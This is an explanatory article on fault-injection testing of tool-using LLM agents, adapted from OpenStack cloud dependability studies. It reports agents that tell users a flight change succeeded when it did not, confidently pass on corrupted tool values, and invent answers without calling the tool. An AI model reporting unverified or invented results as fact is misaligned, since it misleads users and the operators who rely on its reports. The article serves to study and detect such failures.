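# Fault injection for tool-using LLM agents: finding silent failures with methods from cloud dependability testing

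## Faults, failures and tool calls

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system, under controlled conditions, to see how the rest reacts. Engineers have used it for decades on hardware and software whose real faults are too rare or too damaging to wait for. Researchers now apply it to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is a program that lets an LLM carry out a task by calling other software, known as the agent's tools. A tool might search a database, send an email or change an airline booking.

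Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a reservation to a different flight. The agent calls the airline's update tool, the tool returns "success", and the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, but the reservation in the airline's database has not. No program has crashed and no error message has appeared, so neither the customer nor the airline has a reason to check. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns this case into a test by suppressing the update and leaving the tool's acknowledgement unchanged.

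### From fault to failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a system, distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The service a system delivers is its behaviour as perceived by its user, which may be a person or another program. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge the cause to be.

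In the booking example, the fault might be a bug that discards the update. The error is the old flight still recorded in the database. The failure occurs when the tool falsely acknowledges the update, because that is when the caller receives incorrect service.

A fault does not always produce an error, and an error does not always cause a failure. A bug in the code for refunds has no effect until somebody asks for a refund. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and active once it does. An error may then do no harm because a later operation overwrites the wrong value, the system never needs that value, or a redundant copy supplies the right one. If an injected fault stays dormant for a whole run, the run may succeed, but the tester learns nothing about whether the system can cope with the fault.

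A failure in one system can also cause a failure in another. When component A fails, its failure is an external fault for component B, which relies on A, and may cause an error in B. This is called propagation. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents by treating the failure of a tool server as an external fault for the agent. The false "success" is such a failure. It puts a false statement in the text from which the model works, which is the error inside the agent, and the agent itself fails when it tells the customer that the flight has changed.

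The damage a failure does depends a good deal on whether anyone notices it. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signalled if the system's own checks detect it and warn the user, and unsignalled if no warning comes. The safest way to fail is fail-stop behaviour, in which the system halts and reports an error as soon as something goes wrong. A fail-stop booking tool would read the reservation back after writing to it, find the old flight there, and return an error instead of an acknowledgement. The customer would still lack a new flight, but would know it. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues, 2019) used fault injection to examine whether OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform, behaves this way.

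A silent failure, as recent work on agents uses the term, is a wrong result or wrong state that the system presents as success or does not report. A system that fails silently in this sense may still produce plenty of fluent output. In the 2004 taxonomy, this would be an unsignalled failure, and "silent failure" means that a system delivers nothing at all, for instance when a server stops sending messages.

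### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *ReAct* (2022), an early design for agents, alternated the model's written reasoning with actions whose results the model could then read. Agents today run on a loop of much the same kind:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of available tools and the arguments that each one accepts.
2. The model either writes an answer or emits a structured request for a tool call. For the flight change, the request names the update tool and supplies the reservation number and the new flight.
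3. The application runs the call. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses, the model never executes anything itself.
4. The application adds the tool response to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before producing its next output.
5. The model runs again on this longer context. It requests another call, or it writes its final answer and the loop ends.

OpenAI documents the same cycle for its own models. In *ChaosLLM*, a 2025 paper on fault injection for agents, Iannillo writes that the loop stops when the agent decides that it has enough information and that further calls are not worth making. The agent bases that decision largely on earlier tool responses. A false "success" therefore puts a wrong fact into the context and also makes another call, which might have corrected it, seem unnecessary.

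All the information in the agent's context about the reservation's current state came from step 4 or the customer. The agent can check the update by calling a second tool that reads the reservation, but the basic loop doesn't require this. Unless the application removes the false response, it stays in the context and the model reads it again at every later step.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common format for connecting models to data sources. It replaces much of the separate code developers once had to write for each source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open standard with two sides. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as access to a calendar or a booking system. An MCP client is part of the agent's application and communicates with the server for the model.

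The client requests a list of the server's tools and receives each tool's name, description and input schema, a machine-readable description of the form the input must take. When the model requests a call, the client sends the server the tool's name and the arguments. The server returns a result containing the tool's output, normally with a flag called isError that indicates whether the tool failed.

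Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover requests that the server cannot process, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Tool execution errors cover problems in carrying out a valid request, such as an outage in the booking system or a date in the wrong format. Under the specification, clients should pass execution errors to the model and may pass on protocol errors. An error can therefore reach the agent's software without reaching the model.

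*Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, a 2025 proposal by the GitHub contributor fredericbarthelet, describes a booking tool that accepts only future dates. When the server rejected a past date with a protocol error, the client caught the error and didn't pass the reason to the model, so the model kept submitting past dates. The proposal, since accepted, was to return such rejections as execution errors, so that the explanation enters the model's context and the model can choose a valid date.

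MCP also lets a server declare an output schema, and the client should check each result against it. This check catches a missing field or text where a number belongs, but not a false value that fits the schema. If the schema requires a status field containing text, for example, "success" passes whether or not the reservation changed.

### Loud and silent faults

The same flight change can go wrong in a way that is much easier to handle. Suppose the booking system is down and the tool returns an error message to that effect, with the isError flag set to true. This is a loud fault: the agent receives an explicit sign that the call failed. It can try again, look for another route, or tell the customer that the flight has not changed. A silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong response with no error signal. Side by side, the possibilities look like this:

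| | Normal call | Loud fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation in the database | New flight | Old flight | Old flight |
| Content of the tool response | "Success" | "Booking system unavailable; no change made" | "Success" |
| isError flag | False | True | False |

The responses in the first and last columns are identical, so no model could tell them apart from the response alone, and it would be unfair to count receiving the false one as the agent's mistake. The evidence is in the database, and He et al. point out that a later read of the reservation can expose the old flight. An agent can reasonably check the reservation this way before it reports the change to the user.

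Other silent faults leave more of a trace. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a benchmark that sorts tool failures into signalled and unsignalled types, includes a response whose status is "ok" but whose data field is empty. A model that reads it closely can at least see that the value it asked for is missing. Harder to spot is the pattern that *SilentProbe* (2026) calls a silent drop, in which a real service returns a plausible, non-empty response that violates a condition the caller set. A search for direct flights might return a tidy list that includes connecting ones, because the service ignored the filter. (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues use "silent drop" for something quite different, a call that hangs and never returns, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a given experiment injected.)

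Loud and silent faults differ in what the tool returns, but this does not determine whether the agent fails silently. An agent may receive a plain error message, which is a loud fault, and still tell the customer that the flight has changed, which is a silent failure. It may also receive the false "success", which is a silent fault, but then read the reservation, find the old flight and report the problem.

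### Where the false information can go

The airline's error spreads only if the agent acts on it, which He and colleagues call adoption. An agent adopts an injected falsehood when it treats the falsehood, or something derived from it, as fact in a message, a tool call or a handoff to another agent. Using a doubtful claim only to check it does not count as adoption.

The shortest path an error can take is to the user. The customer reads that the flight has moved to Thursday and plans accordingly, and the error is then outside any computer system that could correct it.

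An error can also spread through later calls. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a travel planner that books a trip, enters it in the user's calendar and sends a confirmation by email, each through a separate tool. If a flight change silently failed, such an agent might still move the calendar entry and write to the hotel about the new arrival date. Both calls could work perfectly and return truthful acknowledgements. The calendar and the hotel's inbox would then hold wrong information, even though neither tool had a fault.

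Stored records are probably the worst place for an error to end up, because they outlast the run. If the agent adds a note to the customer's file that the reservation now stands for Thursday, an employee or another agent may read it a week later with no sign that it rests on a single unchecked acknowledgement. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, uses the term silent amplification for a related process in which a tool returns a valid response that leaves out some of the available information, the agent treats it as sufficient evidence, and the agent reports a limitation of the tool as a scientific claim.

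The error may instead disappear, much as the 2004 taxonomy allows, if the agent reads the reservation for some unrelated reason, notices the old flight and repeats the update. In ordinary operation it is hard to know how often this happens, because the logs show the same request, acknowledgement and satisfied customer whether the reported "success" is true or false.

In fault injection, the tester chooses the false information and knows when it entered the run, so they can search for it in every later message, call and record. This may show when such errors go unnoticed and spread through an agent's work. In a similar problem on OpenStack, Cotroneo and colleagues examined whether the platform stopped when something failed, whether its logs recorded the failure, and whether the effects reached other components. Their system ran a prepared sequence of operations, whereas an agent chooses its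 next call as it goes, so two runs with the same false "success" may diverge at the next step.

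## How fault injection was done on a cloud platform, and what it found

OpenStack is open-source software for running a cloud. A user asks it for a virtual machine, a disk or a network, and OpenStack sets one up on shared hardware. Three of its subsystems are Nova, which creates and manages virtual machines; Cinder, which manages volumes (virtual disks that a user can attach to a machine); and Neutron, which manages virtual networks. Each has an API, a set of operations that other programs can call. A single request often needs work from more than one subsystem, so a bug in Nova can damage something that Cinder or Neutron manages.

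When Cotroneo and colleagues tested OpenStack, it had more than nine million lines of code and, even on optimistic assumptions, thousands of undiscovered bugs. They injected new bugs one at a time, rather than looking for the existing ones, and compared what OpenStack reported to its user with what had actually happened to the user's machines, volumes and networks.

### Choosing realistic bugs

A planted bug is of little use if no programmer would have written it. The team therefore started from OpenStack's public bug tracker and read a sample of 179 problem reports, focusing on those that developers had marked as critical and since fixed. They kept 113 in which the cause was a mistake in the code, as opposed to a packaging or installation problem, and in which the discussion linked to the fix. The fix shows exactly what the programmer had got wrong. These were the five commonest types, each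 with a real example from Nova:

| Bug type | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | A call passed the wrong list of exit codes to a function |
| Missing parameter | A database call left out the option to include deleted records |
| Missing function call | The code never refreshed the members of a security group (a set of firewall rules) |
| Wrong return value | A function did not return the network address object that its caller needed |
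| Missing exception handler | The code had no response ready for the error "instance not found" |

The team planted bugs of the same five types throughout the code instead of replaying the original 113. Earlier studies had found that small code changes of this sort produce run-time errors similar to those of real bugs. Replaying the original bugs would have been even more realistic, but each appears only under particular conditions, such as a certain network layout or hardware device, which the team would have had to recreate every time.

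### Planting a bug behind a switch

A program planted the faults. It converted the source code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's statements and their parts, and searched the tree for calls that manage machines, volumes or networks. It then altered or removed one of these calls and converted the tree back into ordinary Python. To create a wrong parameter, it replaced a value with a suitable corrupted one, such as a negative number where the code expected a count.

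Liguori, a member of the team, identifies the program as ProFIPy in a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Fault Injection for Cloud Computing Systems*. *ProFIPy* (Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool's distinctive feature as letting testers write their own rules for what to break. Each rule consists of a code pattern to find and a replacement for it. One example finds any call whose name begins with "delete_", provided that the code ignores the call's result and has other statements before and after it. The replacement removes only the call. The altered program still runs, but the network port or subnet it should have deleted remains. OpenStack's developers had made this mistake before. Another rule finds commands that OpenStack sends to the host's operating system and fills one of their options with random text.

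For the 2019 tests, the tool put the correct code and the faulty code in separate branches of an "if" statement. In Liguori's example, the correct branch looks up the name of a network interface using a network and a port, while the faulty branch leaves out the port. A variable in shared memory determined which branch ran, and an outside program could change it at any moment, so the team could turn a bug on and off while OpenStack was running.

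### Running the same work twice

To avoid planting bugs in code that would never run, the team first checked which parts of the code their test would reach. They added logging to every place where the tool could plant a bug and ran the test once with no fault. Across 2,016 source files this left 911 usable places. Each got one test, with a single bug, in these steps:

1. The injector planted the bug with its switch off and restarted OpenStack's services.
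2. A controller turned the switch on and started the workload, a fixed script that plays the part of a user. The script creates virtual machines with login keys and a security group, attaches volumes to them, builds a virtual network with routers, and gives the machines floating IP addresses to connect them to it.
3. Between API calls, the script checked the state of whatever it had just asked for. After creating a volume, for example, it asked whether the volume was available. After creating a machine, it tried to log in.
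4. The controller turned the switch off and ran the script a second time, on new machines, volumes and networks, without cleaning up after the first round.
5. The team collected the logs, reinstalled OpenStack and restored its database before moving to the next bug.

The state checks served as the test oracle, which determined whether an operation had worked regardless of what the API reported. If an API call returned an error, the script stopped, since a user can't attach a volume to a machine that was never created. If a state check failed but the API had reported no error, the script continued, as a user who trusted the API would have done. This let the team see how far an unnoticed failure could spread before it was detected.

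The second round tests for lasting damage. The bug is off and every resource is new, so any failure in OpenStack must come from something the first round left behind, such as a bad entry in a database.

The team counted a failure as logged only if at least one message appeared at the two highest log levels, ERROR and CRITICAL. A healthy run of OpenStack produces no messages at those levels, but it produces so many warnings and routine messages that an operator could hardly pick out a real problem among them.

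### How the failures came to light

Of the 911 tests, 480 produced a failure. The table divides them by the subsystem that contained the bug and by how the failure showed itself. (The counts in the last three rows follow from percentages in the 2019 paper.)

| | Nova | Cinder | Neutron | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 439 | 269 | 203 | 911 |
| Failures | 231 | 125 | 124 | 480 |
| API error before any failed state check | 93 | 44 | 75 | 212 |
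| Failed state check, API error later | 86 | 58 | 40 | 184 |
| Failed state check, no API error at all | 52 | 23 | 9 | 84 |

The other 431 tests ended without a visible failure, even though the workload reached the altered code in each. Either the bug stayed dormant or its error never reached the user. Cotroneo and colleagues left these tests out of the rest of their analysis because they give no information about how OpenStack behaves after it fails.

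OpenStack was fail-stop in 212 of the 480 failures, meaning the user got an error before any state check had found a problem. In the other 268 (55.8%), it kept running with something already broken. (The 55.8% is a share of the 480 failures, not of "the experiments", as the paper's introduction says. The share of all 911 tests is 29%.) Of those 268 failures, 184 eventually led to an API error. In the remaining 84 (31.3% of the 268), the script finished, every call had apparently worked, and the user was left with, say, a machine that had never started. These 84 failures are like the airline tool that returns "success" without changing the booking.

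The late errors were very late by the standards of a computer system. The team timed the gap between the last moment the faulty code ran and the moment an API error appeared:

| Subsystem with the bug | Median delay when no state check had failed | Median delay after a failed state check | 90th percentile after a failed state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova | 0.21 s | 168 s | 192 s |
| Cinder | 0.01 s | 93 s | 110 s |
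| Neutron | 0.01 s | 166 s | 264 s |

OpenStack either detected a problem almost at once or did not detect it until somebody tried to use the broken resource. The contrast between the first two columns of figures matters more than the exact times, because the long delays depend on how soon the script made its next request. A user who created a machine on Friday and first needed it on Monday would presumably not have seen the error until Monday.

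The operation that attaches a volume to a machine returned more errors than any other, including errors caused by bugs in Nova or Neutron. In a typical case, a bug in Nova stopped a new machine from becoming active, but the call that created the machine returned no error. The failure appeared only later, when the script called Cinder's API to attach a volume to the machine. An engineer who started from that error message would have investigated Cinder first, even though the bug was in Nova.

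### Spread, logs and lasting damage

In 180 of the 480 failures (37.5%), the effects spread beyond the subsystem with the bug. In about two-thirds of those, the error came from a subsystem other than the one with the bug. Some bugs in Neutron affected both Nova and Cinder, including machines and volumes that Neutron does not manage. No bug in Cinder spread to Nova or Neutron.

The logs captured more failures than the API did. Only 41 failures (8.5%) left no log message at the two highest severity levels. But logging was weakest for the failures that had produced no API error. Of the 84 failures that OpenStack never reported to the user, 14 were also missing from the high-level logs, so neither the user nor the operator had any clear sign of them. Neutron had the worst rate, at three failures out of nine, but that sample is too small to draw conclusions about Neutron in general.

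In 36 cases (7.5%), OpenStack still failed in the second round, after the team had switched off the bug. Most often, Nova could no longer create machines. The first round had left Nova's database of machines and Neutron's database of networks in a bad state. Only restoring their earlier contents solved the problem, which on a working cloud could mean a long outage. Checking only that the correct code was back in place would have missed these failures.

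### Why the failures were silent

This is partly because some of OpenStack's code ignores its functions' return values. In one test, the planted bug made a database function return nothing when Nova called it to update a new machine's record. Nova continued without checking the result, which would have immediately shown that the record was missing. A state check then failed, but the logs contained no high-level message. When the team read the logs by hand, they found one suspicious warning, which did not concern the database.

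In another test, the bug removed the step in which Nova attaches a volume to a machine. Checking return values would not have helped, because a call that never happens returns no value and raises no error. The only way to discover the problem was to check whether the volume was attached to the machine, and Nova did not check. Missing calls accounted for 18 of the 41 unlogged failures, more than any other bug type, and wrong return values accounted for another 11.

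OpenStack could check the state of a resource after each operation, much as the test script did, and Cotroneo and colleagues recommend that it should. They suspect that developers leave these checks out because the checks slow the system down and take effort to write. Developers' priorities may be another reason. Cotroneo and colleagues cite research by Gunawi and others on bugs in popular open-source cloud systems, which found that these systems tend to favour availability over correctness. They are designed to keep running after an internal failure so that users don't see an outage, at the risk of giving them wrong results.

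Ordinary tests don't reliably catch software faults. Marques, Laranjeiro and Bernardino (2021), in *Injecting software faults in Python applications*, planted faults in Nova and ran the OpenStack developers' own tests. The unit, functional and integration tests missed many of the faults, although small changes to the unit tests would have caught nearly half of the problems they analysed.

Ordinary monitoring can also miss failures. In *Fault Injection via Code Mutation for Dependability Assessment in Cloud Environments*, Silva and Sousa (2026) planted faults modelled on 31 reported Nova bugs and ran each twice. For nine of the 31, all 17 OpenStack services they monitored still showed as active while virtual machine creation was going wrong. The status display shows whether a process is running and whether it exited cleanly, not whether its answers are correct. Two of the faults also spread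 from Nova to Cinder and stopped users creating volumes. After one of these, restoring the original code did not bring Cinder back, and the researchers had to build a new test environment. The study was small and some of its faults were crude, such as indentation errors, but it found the same kinds of trouble as the 2019 campaign with a different tool.

### How far to trust the percentages

Cotroneo and colleagues accept that some kinds of failure may be over- or under-represented in their tests. They claim only that the dangerous kinds exist and are common enough in those tests to deserve attention. This caution seems right, given how they chose the 911 bugs. They planted one wherever the code offered a suitable place, so the weight of each bug type depended on how many calls of the relevant kind OpenStack contains, not on how often programmers make the mistake or how often users run that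 code. The 55.8% figure is therefore not the chance that the next real OpenStack failure will go unnoticed by its user.

The set-up may also have affected the numbers. All of OpenStack's services ran inside one virtual machine, which kept network problems from distorting the results and made it easy to restore everything after a test. Large clouds spread the same services over many computers. The script also ran the same steps every time, so a failure could surface only if a later step needed the broken resource.

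De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, measured how much the choice of planted bugs affects the failures that follow. They planted bugs from different sources in the same release of OpenStack, ran the same workload, and sorted the resulting failures to compare them.

### A scale for outcomes

The five classes they used are older than cloud computing. Koopman, Sung and colleagues, in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, introduced them in 1997 to describe how operating systems responded to invalid requests, such as an instruction to read from a deleted file. The initials of the classes spell CRASH. De Rosa and colleagues kept the names but had to adapt the meanings:

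| Class | Operating systems, 1997 | OpenStack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes, or several tasks do | A service crashes as it starts, which blocks the workload |
| Restart | One task hangs and needs restarting | An operation hangs and needs a restart |
| Abort | One task ends abnormally | An operation fails at once with an API error |
| Silent | The system returns no error code when it should | The API reports success, but the resource is unusable or inconsistent |
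| Hindering | The system returns the wrong error code | A state check fails, and an API error follows later |

Two of the changes could mislead a reader who knows the original definitions. "Hindering" used to mean an error message that pointed to the wrong cause, and now means one that comes too late. "Abort" used to count as a fault in the operating system, because a robust system would have returned an error code and let the task continue. In the cloud version, an Abort is an operation that returns an error straight away, which the 2019 study counted as the desirable, fail-stop outcome. By the 2026 definitions, the 84 failures that OpenStack never reported in 2019 would be Silent and the 184 that it reported late would be Hindering.

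The letters are ordered from most to least severe for a typical desktop computer, where a frozen machine is worse than a missing error code. Koopman and colleagues point out that other users may rank the failures differently. Designers of fault-tolerant systems usually rely on fail-stop behaviour, so for them a Silent failure may be one of the worst outcomes.

Silent failures are also the hardest to test for. In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) tested 233 operating-system functions automatically by checking that each one neither crashed nor hung, which a computer can do without knowing what the function is for. The method could not detect Silent or Hindering failures, and they saw no way to add this detection on a large scale without detailed information about every function. The OpenStack studies avoided this problem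 by using a state check written for each kind of resource in the workload.

### Different bugs, different failures

De Rosa and colleagues took their bugs from ProFIPy, which uses fixed rules, and from two coding language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, which they had trained further on 5,007 real Python bugs and their corrections. They used the models only to write bugs, and OpenStack was still the system under test. They gave each model a function from Nova or Cinder and asked it to introduce one realistic fault. They accepted the first answer that contained a changed function and was valid in the old version of Python that this OpenStack release needs, and dropped the function after three failed attempts.

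This produced 122 scenarios: 43 from ProFIPy, 38 from DeepSeek and 41 from Qwen. Besides the API's responses and the logs, the researchers recorded whether the altered code had run. They also checked the resources from inside the virtual machine, for example by writing data to an attached volume and reading it back. The results for Nova were as follows:

| Outcome on Nova | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
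|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Abort | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Silent | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Hindering | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| No failure | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Scenarios | 23 | 21 | 22 |

The Silent share was 30.4% with ProFIPy's bugs, 18.2% with Qwen's and 9.5% with DeepSeek's, although OpenStack and the workload were the same in each case. The difference might have arisen because the three sources had not all produced usable bugs for the same functions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the 20 Nova functions that all three had in common. ProFIPy's bugs again caused the most Silent failures, with seven, followed by Qwen's with four and DeepSeek's with two.

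A likely reason is the size of the change. ProFIPy usually alters a single expression or statement, so the program keeps running with a slight error. The language models often rewrote more of the function, and a larger rewrite is more likely to stop a service from starting, which is an obvious failure. This explanation is plausible but rests on reading some of the generated bugs, since the researchers did not classify them all. The numbers are also small. DeepSeek's six Catastrophic failures out of 21, for instance, are compatible with a true rate from 14% to 50%, and De Rosa and colleagues present their comparisons as mainly descriptive.

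The models found some silent failures that a fixed rule might have missed. After one of Qwen's changes, the API accepted a request to attach a volume and reported success, but the volume was unusable. Only an attempt to write data to the volume and read it back revealed the problem. OpenStack can acknowledge such a request before it has done the work, so the work can fail after the user has been told that the request succeeded.

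The part of OpenStack that contained the bug mattered at least as much as the source of the bug. Nova had 13 Silent failures in 66 scenarios, and Cinder had one in 56. De Rosa and colleagues attribute Cinder's low count to its exception handling, which often contained the error or turned it into an explicit one later. ProFIPy's bugs caused no Silent failures in Cinder, but with only 20 scenarios that could easily be chance. The 2019 campaign ran 269 tests on Cinder and found 23 failures that never reached the user.

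The results for spread between components followed a similar pattern to those for silent failures. In Nova, 26.1% of ProFIPy's bugs affected another component without bringing down the whole system, compared with 13.6% of Qwen's and 9.5% of DeepSeek's. In Cinder, all five failures that ProFIPy caused reached another component. This is somewhat at odds with the 2019 result that no Cinder bug spread to Nova or Neutron, though the two studies may have defined component boundaries differently.

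When both language models altered the same Nova function, the outcomes fell into the same class only 55% of the time, but the effects spread equally far 80% of the time. In Cinder the figures were 71% and 88%. A bug's location thus seems to matter more for how far its effects spread than for what the user sees. De Rosa and colleagues suggest that testers who want to study how errors spread favour bugs that leave the program running, because a service that crashes on starting has little chance to pass bad data to anything else.

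## Transferring the procedure to an agent

Most parts of the OpenStack procedure have a counterpart in a test of an agent:

| Part of the test | On OpenStack | On an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | A component, such as Nova | A tool, or another step of the agent's work |
| How the fault gets in | A bug in the component's code | An altered tool response |
| Explicit error | An API exception | Error text in the model's context |
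| Where damage can stay and spread | Shared databases | The context window, the agent's memory, external records |
| Workload | A fixed script of API calls | A suite of tasks, each with a request, tools and starting records |
| Oracle | A state check after each operation | A check of the final records or of the answer |
| Test for lasting damage | The same script again with the bug off | A new task with the fault off and the agent's memory and records left alone |
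| Reset between tests | A reinstalled OpenStack and a restored database | A new context, an empty memory and restored records |

Cotroneo and colleagues planted a bug inside Nova and waited to see whether Nova failed. Someone testing an agent usually injects the fault at a different point, leaving the tool's code alone and altering what the tool returns. The tool's failure is therefore built into the test, which examines what the agent does next. The tester needs to know that a booking tool might acknowledge an update it had not made, but not why. The same approach works for other steps. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes an injector that can sit between the agent and its tools, model calls, safety checks, or other agents it delegates work to.

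An API exception stops a program unless a programmer has written code to handle it, and the OpenStack script stopped at the first API error. An error message in an agent's context carries much the same information, but it doesn't stop the run, and the model decides what to do next. The Model Context Protocol rule on rejected inputs relies on the model being able to choose its next step. A tester should therefore let the run continue after an error and judge how the agent responded.

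The lasting damage in OpenStack was in its databases. A false statement in an agent's context window lasts only until the task ends, but it can persist in external records. It can also persist in the memory that some agents have, which consists of notes that the application saves and loads into later tasks. To repeat the second round of the OpenStack test, the tester would turn off the fault and give the agent a new task without cleaning up the memory or the records.

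Some of the main experiments on agents leave this step out. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gave its agents real files and databases but created a fresh set for every run. He et al. reset their airline and shop records each time. Starting fresh stops one run from contaminating the next, but it also means neither experiment could have found the kind of lasting damage that 36 of the OpenStack tests revealed.

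### An early transfer: ChaosLLM

Roberto Natella co-authored both the OpenStack study and the 2026 injector for MCP agents by Iannillo and colleagues. Owotogbe, who also co-authored the injector, had earlier proposed a similar programme for groups of agents in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025), though without experiments at that stage. Chaos engineering, which Netflix pioneered, means deliberately causing failures in production or production-like systems to see whether they cope. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) describes itself as the first systematic application of chaos engineering to agents, as far as its author knew, but ChaosLLM had appeared the year before.

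Iannillo built ChaosLLM as a wrapper around the line of code that runs a tool call, so the agent's prompts, loop and memory did not change. The wrapper can reject the call, delay the result, never return, or corrupt the real result before the agent sees it. Iannillo tested a standard ReAct agent with a calculator, a search tool, Wikipedia and a date tool. The agent had five short tasks: convert 150 euros to dollars at a given rate, split a restaurant bill with a tip, calculate a body mass index, estimate a driving time, and say who discovered gravity and how many years ago.

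With five fault settings, three OpenAI models (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3) and three repetitions, this made 225 runs. Iannillo compared each answer with one from a fault-free run and set a limit of 60 seconds. Each row below covers 45 runs:

| Fault setting | Correct | Silently wrong | Timed out | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow response | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
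| No response (hang) | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Garbled answer | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Small, plausible error | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

(These counts come from adding up the three models in the paper's table. The paper's text gives 26 silently wrong answers for small errors instead of 24, but the table is consistent, with every row adding up to 45.)

Small errors did the most harm. When the wrapper shifted a number by a random amount or changed one character of a text, the agent confidently gave a wrong answer in about half of the runs. When the output was obvious nonsense, the agent usually dropped the tool and worked out the answer itself, because the tasks were easy enough to do without it. An obvious fault could also lead to a silent failure. When the date tool was unreachable, GPT-4 and its smaller version assumed the year was 2023 and calculated from that.

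Iannillo read the traces of the 15 runs that gave correct answers under a hanging tool and found that the agent had never called the tool in any of them. It had solved the problem unaided, so the fault stayed dormant and these runs are not evidence of fault tolerance. The two wrong answers probably also came without a call, since a call that never returns would have held up the run until the time limit. If so, the agent met this fault in 28 runs and timed out in all of them.

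The same habit may partly explain o3's lead over the other models. It passed on four small errors in 15 runs, compared with nine for GPT-4 and 11 for the smaller version. Iannillo attributes this lead to o3's ability to reason without the tools. The tasks were so easy and the runs so few that these figures are a poor guide to how any of the models would handle a flight booking.

### When the agent never meets the fault

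On OpenStack, one logged run showed which code every later test would reach. An agent may call different tools from one run to the next, so a clean run shows only which tools it called that time.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Two of the fault types could affect only one particular tool, which Kraishan chose from the benchmark's solution so that an agent on the expected route would need it. These faults still took effect in only 71% and 74% of runs. Timeouts and corrupted values, which could affect any tool the agent called, took effect in 99% and 97%.

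A fault can also fire and leave the response unchanged. Kaynar and colleagues used one fault that returns only part of a result. It fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of them there was nothing to cut, for example because the result was a single row. In 118 of their 2,100 runs with any kind of fault, the fault never fired because the agent didn't make the call that would have triggered it.

The tester therefore has to add an activation log, in which the injector records each fault that fires and whether it changed the response. This information is hard to reconstruct afterwards. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran trials in which a tool's response was either lost or late, but kept no direct record of which had happened. Xu had to add that record and run more trials.

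It is less clear how to treat runs in which no fault fired. Counting them as successes makes an agent look more robust than it is. When Iannillo and colleagues excluded the 55 of their 450 runs that received no fault, the measured drop in the task score grew from 60% to 67%. Kraishan also excluded such runs, keeping 1,310 of 1,536. But exclusion introduces another bias, because the agent's choices then determine which runs remain. An agent that uses the faulty tool only when a task is going badly would look less robust than it is. Kaynar and colleagues report all their faulted runs and state how many had no effective fault. It is probably safest to publish the result both with and without these runs.

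### When the agent answers without the tool

In ChaosLLM, the agent could skip the calculator and still answer correctly. An agent can also skip the tool and make up the answer. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument in the first tool call of each run, for instance by replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The fault barely changed the share of wrong answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was 94.9% without the fault and 95.4% with it.

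This was because the model had run no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so the injector had no call to corrupt. The model tended to write a tool request and a final answer in a single output, and the program around it accepted the answer without running the request. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gurram had credited this model with rejecting 95% of the injected faults. Any agent that ignores its tools will score well if the score is based only on how much the fault changes the result.

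The tester must add a check that the agent ran the right tool and based its answer on what the tool returned. Gurram's check covers the tools called, the arguments they received, any records changed, and the values in the final answer. The fault-free runs need the same check, because an agent that invents all its answers would otherwise appear unaffected by faults.

Guesses are also easier to detect when the task requires a tool. A model can multiply 150 by 1.1 without one, but it has to call the booking system to find out whether a particular reservation is now for Thursday. If it answers that question without a call, the tester knows the answer is a guess. Iannillo suggests that agents could avoid some hangs by calling tools only when they need them. That is sensible for arithmetic but doesn't help the airline's agent, whose task depends on the booking system.

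### When the agent corrects itself

The OpenStack script never repaired anything, but an agent may read the reservation, find the old flight and send the update again.

He and colleagues saw this reversal in tests that suppressed booking updates. In 27 runs, the agent relied on the false "success" before it saw the unchanged reservation. In 26 of those runs, it had dropped the false claim by the end.

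A check made only at the end could therefore miss a failure that had already done harm, for instance if the agent told the customer that the flight had changed before it read the reservation. He et al. point out that dropping a false claim doesn't show that the agent has undone the claim's earlier effects. A check made too early counts a run as failed even when the agent is one step away from verifying the update and repairing it.

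The tester needs an ordered record of the whole run that shows when the false response arrived, when the agent first relied on it, when evidence against it appeared, and what the agent did next. The final check should cover messages and other records as well as the reservation. Kraishan does part of this by separately scoring whether the agent treated the response as a problem, whether it changed its next action, and whether the task ended in the right state.

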